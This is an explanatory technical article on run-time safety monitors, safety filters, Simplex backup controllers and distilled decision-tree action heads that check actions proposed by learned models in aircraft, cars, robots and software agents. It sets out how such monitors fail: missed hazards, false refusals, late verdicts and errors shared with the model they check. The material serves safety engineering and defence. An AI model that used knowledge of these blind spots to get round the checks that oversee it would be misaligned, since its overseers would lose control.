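# Safety monitors and interpretable action heads placed after learned proposal models in world-model-based control

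## How a learned proposal is separated from its check

A growing number of robots, vehicles and software agents choose their actions with a large neural network trained on recorded behaviour or simulated experience. Engineers can seldom prove that such a network is safe, because it is too complex and changes too often. Many designs therefore add a second, usually simpler component after the network. It checks each action before it takes effect and can change or block it.

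A check can also be separated from a human pilot's control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, then predicted an impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS could not have flown the training exercise, but to prevent the crash it needed only the aircraft's motion, a map of the terrain and one escape manoeuvre. In a learned system, the pilot is replaced by a proposal model, meaning the learned component that suggests the next action or trajectory, and the check still sits behind it.

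### The control loop

A machine of this kind repeats a short cycle, often many times a second:

1. Sensors deliver an observation, such as camera images, joint angles and speed.
2. A neural network called an encoder compresses the observation and its recent history into a latent state, a list of numbers far shorter than the raw images.
3. The proposal model turns the latent state into a proposed action, or into a "chunk" of several actions to carry out in a row.
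4. The check accepts, changes or refuses the proposal.
5. The motors execute whatever action comes out of step 4.
6. The surroundings change, partly because of that action, and the sensors deliver a new observation.

Recorded data make a poor test because of step 6. A small steering error puts a car somewhere the recorded driver never was, and the next decision starts from there. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it observes next, which doesn't happen when a recorded drive is replayed. The unfamiliar position is also an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations used to train or calibrate a model and those it meets in use.

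Many of these systems contain, or were trained inside, a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow from a given action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two parts. An encoder *e* maps the history *h* of observations and actions to a latent state, *z* = *e*(*h*). A predictor then gives a probability for each possible next state *z′*, written *p*(*z′* | *z*, *a*), where *a* is the action being considered. Feeding each predicted state back into the predictor with another action produces an imagined sequence of any length. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls this a rollout, to distinguish it from a trajectory in the real environment. A decoder can turn the latent states back into pictures for a person to inspect, although the latent states may already have lost the detail that matters.

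### Three uses of a world model

One use of a world model is planning at run time. An optimiser generates candidate action sequences, the world model predicts where each leads, and the robot starts executing the best one. For example, a robot arm pushing a mug to a marked spot might compare a hundred pushes before making one. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) divides the work this way and uses the latent model only to rank proposals, which fixes the number of predictions per step in advance. Prediction is slow, though, and the paper cites 16 seconds per action step for one latent planner and roughly four minutes for a comparison that used Cosmos, a generative world model.

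Training a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) in imagination moves that computation to before deployment. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes Dreamer, an agent trained on thousands of parallel rollouts in latent space. Dreamer averaged 823 points across 20 simulated control tasks, against 332 for PlaNet, an earlier system that planned online with a latent model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that Dreamer 4 learned from recorded data alone to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. A policy trained this way may never use the world model again, though Wang and colleagues point out that it can keep the biases of the imagined experience.

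World models can also be used to judge movements proposed by another model. Many current robots run a vision-language-action model, a network that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to movements. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* notes that such a policy has no representation of what its action will cause and no mechanism for abstaining. *DreamAvoid* (2026) adds the missing prediction with a separate world model. Shortly before a delicate step, such as inserting a plug into a socket, it samples several candidate movements from the unchanged policy. The world model generates a short video of each one, a second network scores the videos, and the robot executes the movement with the highest score. Across four real-world tasks, the success rate was 72.5%, compared with 48.8% for the policy alone. These figures measure the whole system, including the trigger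 for looking ahead and the sampling of alternatives, so they do not show how accurate the scoring step is.

### Monitors, safety filters and readable action heads

A monitor only returns a verdict or a risk score on a proposed action. *StepSafe* (2026), which monitors software agents, returns one of three verdicts before each action (continue, ask or stop), along with the earliest record in the agent's log that supports the verdict. According to *WAtcher* (2026), most robot monitors detect failures during or after execution, and only a few score an action before it takes effect.

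A safety filter combines a monitor with either a backup policy, which takes control when the monitor rejects a proposed action, or a rule for correcting actions. *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), describes a scheme consisting of a monitor, a fallback and an intervention rule. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) still builds on that scheme.

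The monitor in that scheme predicts where the proposed action would leave the machine and checks whether the backup policy could still avoid failure from there, that is, whether the machine would remain in the recoverable set. It does not judge whether the action is a good one. The guarantee follows by induction. If the backup can keep the machine safe from its starting state, and the filter accepts only actions that preserve this property, then the backup can still avoid failure at every later step, whatever the proposal model suggests and even if the backup never has to act. This guarantee holds only as far as the filter's description of the machine and its disturbances is correct.

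An interpretable action head is a final decision component, such as a small decision tree or rule set, whose logic a person can read. It chooses the action, whereas a safety monitor judges an action that another component has proposed. Developers often build one by distillation, which means training a simple model to imitate a complicated one. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils a neural policy into a decision tree with DAgger, an algorithm that collects training examples from situations the tree encounters as well as those the original policy encounters. This makes the tree's small mistakes less likely to lead it into situations for which it has no examples.

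Besides trees, a readable policy can be a formula or a program. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) reduced the neural policy of a simulated grazing creature to a single formula, which sends the creature to where there is most grass, provided the amount exceeds the creature's age on a normalised scale. The formula agreed with the network on 509 of 512 random inputs. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no neural policy and writes policies as programs directly from a world model that exists as readable source code. Readability helps an engineer find a bad rule before deployment, but it doesn't block bad actions at run time, so a readable head may need a monitor as much as a neural one does.

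### Four responses to a bad proposal

The system can switch to a backup controller. The F-16's Auto GCAS has only one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, so engineers could verify it in advance. Switching is abrupt, though, and near the edge of the safe region control can flicker between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter, and it wears out actuators. A release rule helps reduce chatter; Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

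A gentler filter corrects the action by choosing the acceptable action closest to the proposal. Among all actions that satisfy the safety constraint, it picks the *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖², where *u*ₚ is the proposal. If the proposal is to approach a person at 2 metres per second and the constraint allows at most 0.5, the robot approaches at 0.5. A proposal that already satisfies the constraint passes through unchanged. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, warn that close to the limit there may be no acceptable action, so a correcting filter still needs a backup.

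Choosing another candidate, as *DreamAvoid* does, keeps the robot working on its task. The proposal model must be able to produce meaningfully different candidates, and *DreamAvoid* injects noise into the policy's sampling process to get them. Ranking alone gives no protection when every candidate is bad, because the system still selects the highest-ranked one unless it also has a minimum score.

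The last response is to stop, which is easy for a software agent that has not yet sent its command but can be hard for a machine in motion. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1, as Gao and colleagues summarise it, distinguishes cutting power at once (category 0), stopping under control and then cutting power (category 1), and stopping under control with the power left on (category 2). Cutting power can make an arm drop its load, and freezing a legged robot in mid-stride can make it fall. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes supervisors that aim for a "minimal risk condition", such as a standstill on the road shoulder. A car needs working steering and some knowledge of its surroundings to get there.

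### Why a check can be simpler than the model it checks

A driving policy has to merge, yield, keep its passengers comfortable and reach its destination, while a check on the same car may only have to detect when the braking distance is about to exceed the gap ahead. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the check is generally easier to verify than the main controller, and that verifying it does not get harder as the controller grows more complex. Engineers also don't have to verify the check again each time someone changes the controller, which may be the larger benefit for a network that developers retrain every few weeks.

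Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot exploring a building without a map. The filter rejects any action after which the robot could not brake to a stop within space its sensors have already confirmed to be free. When it rejects an action, it brakes the robot instead. The filter needs the robot's position and dynamics, the confirmed free space and a braking command, but no information about the robot's task. It works with any proposal model, provided the building is static and the perception system correctly identifies free space.

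They also show that an ideal filter would restrict the machine no more than safety requires, because it would refuse only actions after which nothing could keep the machine safe. Nobody can compute this filter for most real robots; standard numerical methods handle at most about six continuous state variables. Practical filters either refuse more actions than necessary or, where a neural network replaces the exact calculation, lose the safety guarantee.

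The argument for simplicity fails when recognising danger is about as hard as doing the task. The braking filter assumes that something has already separated free space from obstacles. If only a learned vision system can do that, the check must also solve the hard part of the problem. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) addresses this case. According to the paper, existing filters keep the machine consistent with a backup that never uses learned outputs, which is much too conservative for a task that depends on learned perception. Its design uses learned perception in normal operation and triggers a fallback when a monitor detects that perception has failed. Because the monitor can also be wrong, the paper designs the controller and monitor together to allow for the monitor's mistakes.

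Some hazards have no simple physical signature. In examples from Gao and colleagues, closing the gripper on the wrong cup may not trigger any alarm about the robot's own health, and a limit on speed or force will not prevent a household robot from mixing two incompatible cleaning agents. People nearby add another difficulty, because a filter that assumes worst-case behavior from everyone can leave a machine unable to move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp when they could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway. A less cautious filter has to predict what people will do, so it is no longer a simple check.

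### How each layer can fail

| Failure | Where it arises | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | World model | The predicted outcome of an action differs from the outcome the action would have. |
| Planner exploiting model error | Planner | The search settles on an action because the world model wrongly predicts a good outcome for it. |
| Missed hazard | Monitor | The monitor accepts an unsafe proposal. |
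| False refusal | Monitor | The monitor rejects a safe proposal. |
| Late verdict | Monitor | The verdict is correct but comes too late for any response to prevent the harm. |
| Unsafe backup | Backup policy | The action that follows a refusal itself leads to harm. |
| Common-mode failure | Proposal model and check | One error defeats both together. |

The lead time is the interval between an alarm and the failure it warns of. A monitor must raise the alarm early enough for the backup to take over and finish its manoeuvre within that interval. A more thorough monitor can therefore be worse if its checks take longer. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that the time a system spends on diagnosis may cause the collision it is trying to avoid.

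### Counting missed hazards and false refusals

Suppose a proposal model makes 100,000 proposals, of which 100 are hazardous. The monitor catches 95% of the hazards and refuses 2% of the safe proposals. It therefore catches 95 hazards, misses 5, and wrongly refuses 1,998 of the 99,900 safe proposals. About 95% of its 2,093 alarms are false.

Neither error rate looks bad by itself. The trouble is that safe proposals outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1, so a small percentage of them swamps everything else. At ten proposals a second the whole run would take under three hours, with a false refusal every five seconds on average. Even a monitor that refused only 0.1% of safe proposals would make about 100 false refusals, so roughly half its alarms would still be false. (An alarm does not count as false merely because nothing bad happened afterwards. The intervention may have prevented it, and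 so these counts require some independent way of telling which proposals were hazardous.)

How much false refusals matter depends on the machine. One F-16 pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb with no ground in the way, would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers accordingly ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues note that the priorities reverse for lift doors, because failing to detect a person is serious and reopening needlessly does little harm.

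A pilot experiment in *DreamAvoid* shows the trade-off between missed failures and false refusals. It used 40 recorded attempts to plug in a charger, 22 of which had failed. A general-purpose vision-language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, predicted which attempts would fail from a moment just before contact. Given the planned joint movements as text, it flagged all 22 failures but also 17 of the 18 successes. Given a world model's video of the same movements, it flagged only 2 successes but missed 6 failures. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 80%, though with 40 attempts the margins of error are wide and overlap. The video-based judge is more useful for getting chargers plugged in, but it would be the wrong choice if a failed attempt could injure someone. At its false-refusal rate of 2 in 18, it would also wrongly refuse about 11,100 of the 99,900 safe proposals above, which is a good reason to run such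 a judge only at delicate moments.

Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 hazards come from an error that the monitor shares with the proposal model. For example, both might read the same latent state, and the encoder might have left out a dark object on a dark floor. The monitor catches none of those 40. It still catches 95% of the other 60, which is 57, so it misses 43 hazards in total instead of 5. An engineer who had tested the monitor only on hazards that don't come from a shared error would still report a 95% catch rate.

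Adding a second monitor of the same quality barely helps if it has the same blind spot. Both monitors miss the 40 shared hazards, and adding the second only cuts the remaining misses from 3 to less than one. If the monitors' false refusals are independent, the total number of false refusals nearly doubles, to about 3,960.

A proposal model and its check can share errors for several reasons. Wang and colleagues point to models that use the same internal representation and training data both to predict the future and to choose or score actions. Gao and colleagues add that stale position estimates can reach both the planner and the filter, and that a fault in shared power, memory or processor scheduling can disable both at once. Such faults can also make a backup dangerous. If the navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it tests its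 inputs and does not start a recovery when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

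## Simplex: switching to a simple backup controller

Auto GCAS and the exploring robot's braking filter both follow the Simplex architecture. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) set out the reasoning behind it and questioned the common belief that software becomes robust when engineers build several different versions of it. The alternative, as Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, was to switch between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, so that the system gains the features of the first and keeps the safety of the second.

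Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program, Bubble Sort, always sorts correctly, but cannot prove the same of a faster, more complicated one. They can still use the fast program if a small verified component stops it from adding, deleting or altering items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or misses its deadline, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, whether the first attempt comes from the fast program or from a person sorting by hand.

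A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether the command is the right one. Sha instead judges the state that the command leads to. If the command might make the machine unstable, the system rejects it; "otherwise we give it the benefit of doubt." Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

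Simplex is still used with much larger models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) choose it as the run-time layer for vehicles and robots that contain large general-purpose networks.

### The recoverable set and the proof

In a Simplex system, the monitor and the switch to the backup policy together form the decision module. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give a compact definition of the states in which the backup can be trusted. Write *s* for the current state, *f*(*s*, *a*) for the state one time step after action *a*, and *β*(*s*) for the action the backup would take in *s*. The recoverable set *R* is the largest set of states with two properties:

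- No state in *R* is a failure, such as a collision.
- If *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) is in *R* too, so the backup never leaves the set.

A machine can be outside *R* before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer brake in time. *R* also depends on the backup controller. A car whose backup can only brake may have fewer recoverable states than one whose backup can also steer around an obstacle.

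The decision module accepts a proposed action *a* in state *s* only if *f*(*s*, *a*) is in *R*. Otherwise it executes *β*(*s*). Written out in full, the induction behind the safety guarantee has three steps:

1. The machine starts in a state *s*₀ that belongs to *R*.
2. Suppose the state *s*ₜ at step *t* belongs to *R*. If the module accepts the proposal, the next state is in *R*, because that was the condition for accepting it. If the module refuses, the backup acts, and the next state is in *R* by the second property above.
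3. Every state the machine reaches is therefore in *R*, and by the first property none of them is a failure.

The safety guarantee would hold even if a random-number generator made the proposals. But it does not ensure that the system does useful work, since a module that refuses every proposal also satisfies it.

Phan and colleagues list several ways to test whether an action is acceptable. If the machine's behaviour is predictable, the module can simulate one time step and check whether the result lies in *R*. Otherwise, the module has to compute every state the machine might reach in that step and check them all. A cruder method shrinks *R* by the furthest the state could move in one step and rejects every proposal made while the state is outside the smaller set. This needs very little computation, but it rejects harmless actions near the edge. All three methods need a description of *R*.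 For a braking car, this is a one-line formula, but nobody has one for a robot arm that works from camera images, so researchers have trained networks to estimate the set instead.

### A worked example with a braking car

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its decision module checks a new proposal every 0.1 s. The backup policy is to brake at the car's maximum of 6 m/s². The proposal model outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s².

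If the module accepts the proposal, the car travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m before the next check and reaches 20.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.2² / (2 × 6) = 34.00 m, so the total distance is about 36.0 m, compared with 20² / (2 × 6), or about 33.3 m, if the car brakes at once.

With the obstacle 35.5 m away, the module rejects the proposed action and brakes, and the car stops about 2.2 m short. If the module had accepted the action, the car would have hit the obstacle at about 2.5 m/s, even with full braking from the next check onwards. A module that checked only the present state would have accepted it, because the car can still stop from 35.5 m.

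The same module would accept a proposal to hold the speed steady. The car would travel 2 m during that step and then need 33.3 m to brake, which leaves about 17 cm to spare. One step later the car has to brake, whatever the proposal. This would feel very late to a passenger, but it follows from a rule that interferes as little as possible.

The 17 cm figure holds only if the module's information is correct. The table shows what happens in the same situation when one assumption at a time is false. In each case, the module refuses at an indicated 35.5 m.

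| Assumption | Example of an error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state | The obstacle is really 33 m away | Impact at 2 m/s |
| Correct dynamics | The road is wet and the car brakes at only 5 m/s² | Impact at 6.7 m/s |
| Bounded delay | The brakes take an unplanned 0.2 s to act | Impact at 4.7 m/s |
| A backup that works | The brakes fail completely | Impact at 20 m/s |

Engineers can allow for such errors in advance. If they plan for 5 m/s² of braking, a delay of 0.2 s and a distance error of 2.5 m, the module requires 48.5 m instead of 35.3 m before it lets the car hold its speed. On a dry road with everything working, any refusal of that proposal between those two distances is a false alarm. The extra margin protects against ordinary errors, but no margin helps when the brakes fail.

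Sha also requires that faults in the complex software not corrupt the simple component or the code that switches to it, a condition the braking formula leaves out. The state estimate is another weak point when it comes from a neural network. Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report "unknown" when they are unsure, so that later components don't treat a guess as a fact. A backup can also work as designed and still cause injury, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in 2023.

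### Auto GCAS: the same rule applied to a pilot

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path its roll and pull-up would follow, allowing for a short delay before the manoeuvre begins, and takes over when that path comes too close to the ground. The recoverable set consists of the states from which this one manoeuvre clears the terrain. The manoeuvre suits a fighter, which can climb steeply. A loaded transport aircraft cannot pull as hard or climb as fast, so the same backup would have a much smaller recoverable set.

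The system also must not interfere with pilots who fly low on purpose. Its designers therefore wanted it to act at the last moment, when only a hard manoeuvre would still work, and they call an earlier intervention a nuisance. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended partly on the system avoiding nuisances, on the recovery resembling what a pilot would have done, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

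Pilots also wanted the final say, and according to an account from NLR, the test team at first let the pilot override the system at any time. The team reconsidered after tests close to the terrain, where even a slight input in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum altitude. If a person can override the backup, the induction holds only if that person also keeps the aircraft in the recoverable set.

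Before the system entered service, it performed more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 test project, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The base also reports that subsequent changes to the predictions and altitude buffers widened the protection and reduced nuisance activations.

The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014, and the system had saved two pilots within four months, according to Air Force Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop it, later counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed case in July 2020. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. By April 2022 the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and, for the first time, three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots*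 (2022). In December 2026 the head of the Israeli division of Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Some of these cases are persuasive evidence about the checking layer itself, because nobody was flying the aircraft when the system took over. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over a Nevada range. The system engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

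The tallies count only rescues, though, not needless activations or crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they cannot be used to calculate rates of missed hazards or false refusals. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, but that figure matches an older test result. *Software proves effective in avoiding aircraft crashes* (Cragg, 2009), published five years before the system entered service, attributes a 98% effectiveness rate to a NASA test director.

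Most of the design would work just as well behind a learned proposal model, because the check doesn't rely on anything that changes when software replaces the pilot. Sha's examples include a hospital pump that must stay safe however often a patient presses the button for more painkiller. The nuisance rule could be looser, since there would be no pilot to lose trust in the system and switch it off, but needless recoveries would still interrupt the mission.

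The operational record transfers less well. Trained pilots seldom fly towards the ground by mistake, but a poorly trained network might repeatedly reach the edge of the recoverable set, so any error in the terrain map or the flight model would matter far more often. The ground also stays still, whereas most robots work around moving people and vehicles. The Air Force is now flying F-16s under the control of AI agents, but for now it also relies on people. According to AFRL's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, an agent controlled one of the modified jets in flight in July 2026 while a pilot in the cockpit monitored it.

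### Neural Simplex: handing control back and retraining

In early versions of Simplex, a single dangerous proposal disabled the advanced controller until a person switched it back on. This makes sense if the controller is a faulty program, but it wastes a neural network that is usually right. Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, returns control automatically and uses the refused proposals to improve the network.

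To avoid chatter, control should not return to the network as soon as its next proposal is acceptable. One of the paper's methods simulates the network for several steps and returns control only if the decision module would accept every action. The other requires the system to be some distance inside the edge of the recoverable set. For the paper's simulated rover at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the module refuses an action that would bring the nearest obstacle closer than 0.41 m, and returns control only when that distance is at least 0.81 m.

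*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a timer instead. Its delivery robot has to stay within 1 m of its planned path on a narrow pavement. After a refusal, a conventional path-following controller keeps control for a minimum time, so that the robot settles before the learned controller takes over again. Without such a delay, switching back and forth between two controllers can make the robot unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own.

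While the backup controller is in control, the neural network keeps proposing actions, which are not executed. A simulator computes what each action would have done, and the training algorithm heavily penalizes any that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set. The decision module stays in place throughout, so retraining cannot weaken the safety guarantee even if it makes the network worse.

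The penalty is essential. In a separate experiment, the team trained controllers for a simulated pendulum behind a filter that replaced each dangerous action with a safe one, and the algorithm learned only from the replacement. In all 1,000 test runs, these controllers proposed a dangerous action, on average after about 15 steps. Controllers trained with penalties never did so in 1,000 runs of 500 steps each. The result was the same for two learning algorithms. A filter can therefore keep training from correcting a network's faults, and removing the filter later would be a serious mistake.

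For the rover, the team ran the complete system from 10,000 starting points, and the backup took over in 456 of the runs, including those where the refused action would not have ended in a collision. The team then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points, before and after about 71,000 retraining updates. Runs with an unacceptable proposal fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Partway through retraining, after 20,000 updates, the network made fewer dangerous proposals but ran out of time more often than at the start. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 updates, probably because retraining concentrates on situations the rover meets. However, the team trained and tested the rover among the same 12 obstacles, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform at a new site.

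A simulated artificial pancreas is a harder case for the backup, because no controller can take insulin back out of a patient. The backup can only switch off the pump, so it has to act well before blood sugar becomes dangerously low. The team deliberately undertrained the network, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward. This is good evidence that the method can repair a bad controller, but weaker evidence that it would improve one that was already well trained.

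### Black-Box Simplex: checking the backup's plan

Neural Simplex still needs a backup that engineers have verified in advance, and for many machines they cannot produce one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop that requirement. Their decision module checks a specific backup plan at every step, before the machine needs it:

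1. The proposal model suggests one command.
2. An unverified backup controller builds a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and should end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as a standstill.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe, it replaces the plan in storage. If it is unsafe, the module keeps the old plan.
4. The machine executes the first command of the stored plan, and the rest remains in storage for the next step.

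The safety argument is now an induction over the stored plan. The system starts with a safe plan, replaces it only with another safe plan, and otherwise continues with what is left of the old one. A faulty backup controller or a slow check can therefore make the machine overly cautious but not unsafe. If the simulation misses its deadline, the module rejects the new plan and continues with the stored one. The decision module and its model of the machine must still be correct.

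Mehmood and colleagues first tried the design on simulated robots that had to cross a circle without coming within 1.7 units of each other. With 12 robots, the module rejected the proposed plan 10 times. All the robots reached their targets, and the smallest separation was 1.724 units.

The second test used simulated F-16s. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a large circle and flew towards the opposite side, so they would all have met in the middle. The backup was a set of neural networks that compress the rules of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The team had good reasons not to trust this backup: most analysis of the rules had covered only two aircraft at a time, nobody had proved the compressed version safe, and the rules assume an aircraft starts turning at once, whereas an F-16 has to roll first. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet,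 three times the usual threshold for a near mid-air collision. The table gives the smallest distance between any two aircraft.

| Aircraft | Neural networks used directly | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three and fifteen aircraft, the backup was unsafe on its own, but the system was safe with the check added. With four aircraft, the networks kept the aircraft safe on their own but sent them on wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly much closer to their intended straight lines. In the largest group, the aircraft circled the centre, although nobody had programmed them to.

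The margin of half a foot with fifteen aircraft was possible because the decision module predicted the flights with the same model that the test used to simulate them. The test setup therefore guaranteed correct dynamics, the assumption most likely to fail on a real aircraft. The team added sensor noise and disturbances to its analysis of seven robots, which have much simpler dynamics, and the extra computation took about two milliseconds. The same analysis for fifteen F-16s would require tracking every state that 240 interacting variables could reach. The team considers this unlikely to be feasible with existing tools, so the F-16 guarantee applies only to flight without gusts or sensor errors.

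## Decision trees as readable action heads

In a Simplex system, engineers leave the neural network unchanged and prove properties of the parts around it. They can also replace the network with rules simple enough to analyse directly. People can write such rules, as with the driving rules that GuardLTF places after a frozen neural planner, or an algorithm can derive them from a network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy. After training, the tree chooses the actions without running the network.

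A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no questions. Each internal node compares one input with a threshold, such as whether a pole leans more than two degrees to the right, and each leaf names an action. Every path from the top to a leaf is therefore a short list of inequalities. A solver can work through the paths as separate cases, which is much harder with a neural network because each layer mixes all its inputs.

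### How VIPER trains a tree

VIPER extends DAgger, an imitation algorithm that collects examples from states the tree itself encounters. VIPER needs the trained network and an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward if the machine takes action *a* in state *s* and follows the network from then on.

1. The network controls the machine for several runs, and VIPER records each state along with the network's action.
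2. VIPER gives each recorded state the weight *w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*). Here *V*(*s*) is the value of following the network, and the minimum is the value of the worst available action.
3. It draws a training set from the records, picking states in proportion to their weights.
4. CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm, fits a tree to this set.
5. The new tree controls the machine for the next runs. The network labels each state the tree reaches with the action it would have taken there. VIPER adds these examples to the records and returns to step 2.
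6. After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation.

The weight measures how much a wrong action could lower the score. Suppose the ball in a game of Pong is far from the paddle and moving away. The paddle has time to recover from almost any move, so the worst action might lose 0.01 points. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, a wrong move loses about one point, and VIPER draws that state 100 times as often. The tree can then use its few splits on states where the move strongly affects the score, instead of reproducing the network's arbitrary choices while the ball is away. In Atari Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score with 769 nodes, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967.

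Bastani and colleagues also construct a small artificial task in which the number of mistakes a policy makes is a very poor guide to its reward. One policy disagrees with the best policy in a single state and earns no reward, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum.

However, the weights come from the network's estimates. If the network wrongly rates a dangerous state as harmless, VIPER gives that state little weight, and the tree ends up with the same weakness. For networks that don't estimate *Q*, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action, so the weight reflects how much these probabilities differ between actions. The paper's theoretical guarantee also doesn't apply to trees, because it requires a kind of training objective that trees lack.

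### What the Pong and cart-pole proofs cover

The team tested VIPER on Pong, a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, and cart-pole, in which a cart must move to keep a hinged pole upright. All four trees in the table had perfect scores.

| Task | Nodes | Property proved | Model used in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | The action stays the same under small changes to the inputs, at five chosen states | None |
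| Toy Pong | 31, before a repair | The paddle never misses, after the repair | The toy game's exact rules |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | A linear approximation |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 3, with a formula at each leaf | The system settles at its target from a small region around it | A polynomial approximation |

The Atari result is the weakest. The team had no model of the game's dynamics, so it could not prove that the tree ever returns a ball. It could only calculate how far the inputs around a given state can shift before the tree picks another action, and that distance can be as large for a wrong action as for a right one. The calculation took less than three seconds per state. On a comparable neural network, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after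 an hour.

In toy Pong, the team knew the rules exactly, so they could attempt a safety proof. The proof is by induction. If every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen comes back up within 40 steps, the game never ends. The team checked this claim with Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Although the tree had played perfectly in tests, Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss. The original network did not fail from that position, but nobody could tell whether it failed from others.

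The tree's readability helped the team repair it. They used the counterexample to find a region where the tree took a plainly bad action, then added one question at the top of the tree to override it. Lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units also removed the problem. After either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the paddle never misses. This is good evidence that a tree makes faults easier to find and fix, but it comes from a frictionless game with only five state variables.

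For the cart-pole that moves right, a tree with a single question achieves a perfect score of 200 steps, but the proof covers only the first ten steps. For the balancing task, the team wanted to prove that the system always settles at its target. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it had this property, since a perfect score requires only that the pole not fall too far. The team had to train a new tree from a conventional controller that already had stability guarantees.

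Harder movements need much bigger trees. VIPER's tree for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, scored 4,014 compared with the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read.

### A tree that acts and a tree that helps to check

Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, object that a tree distilled from a network only approximates it, and they train their trees directly by reinforcement learning instead. The objection matters a great deal if the network stays in control and the tree only describes it. It matters less for VIPER, because the tree replaces the network and the proofs therefore apply to the controller itself.

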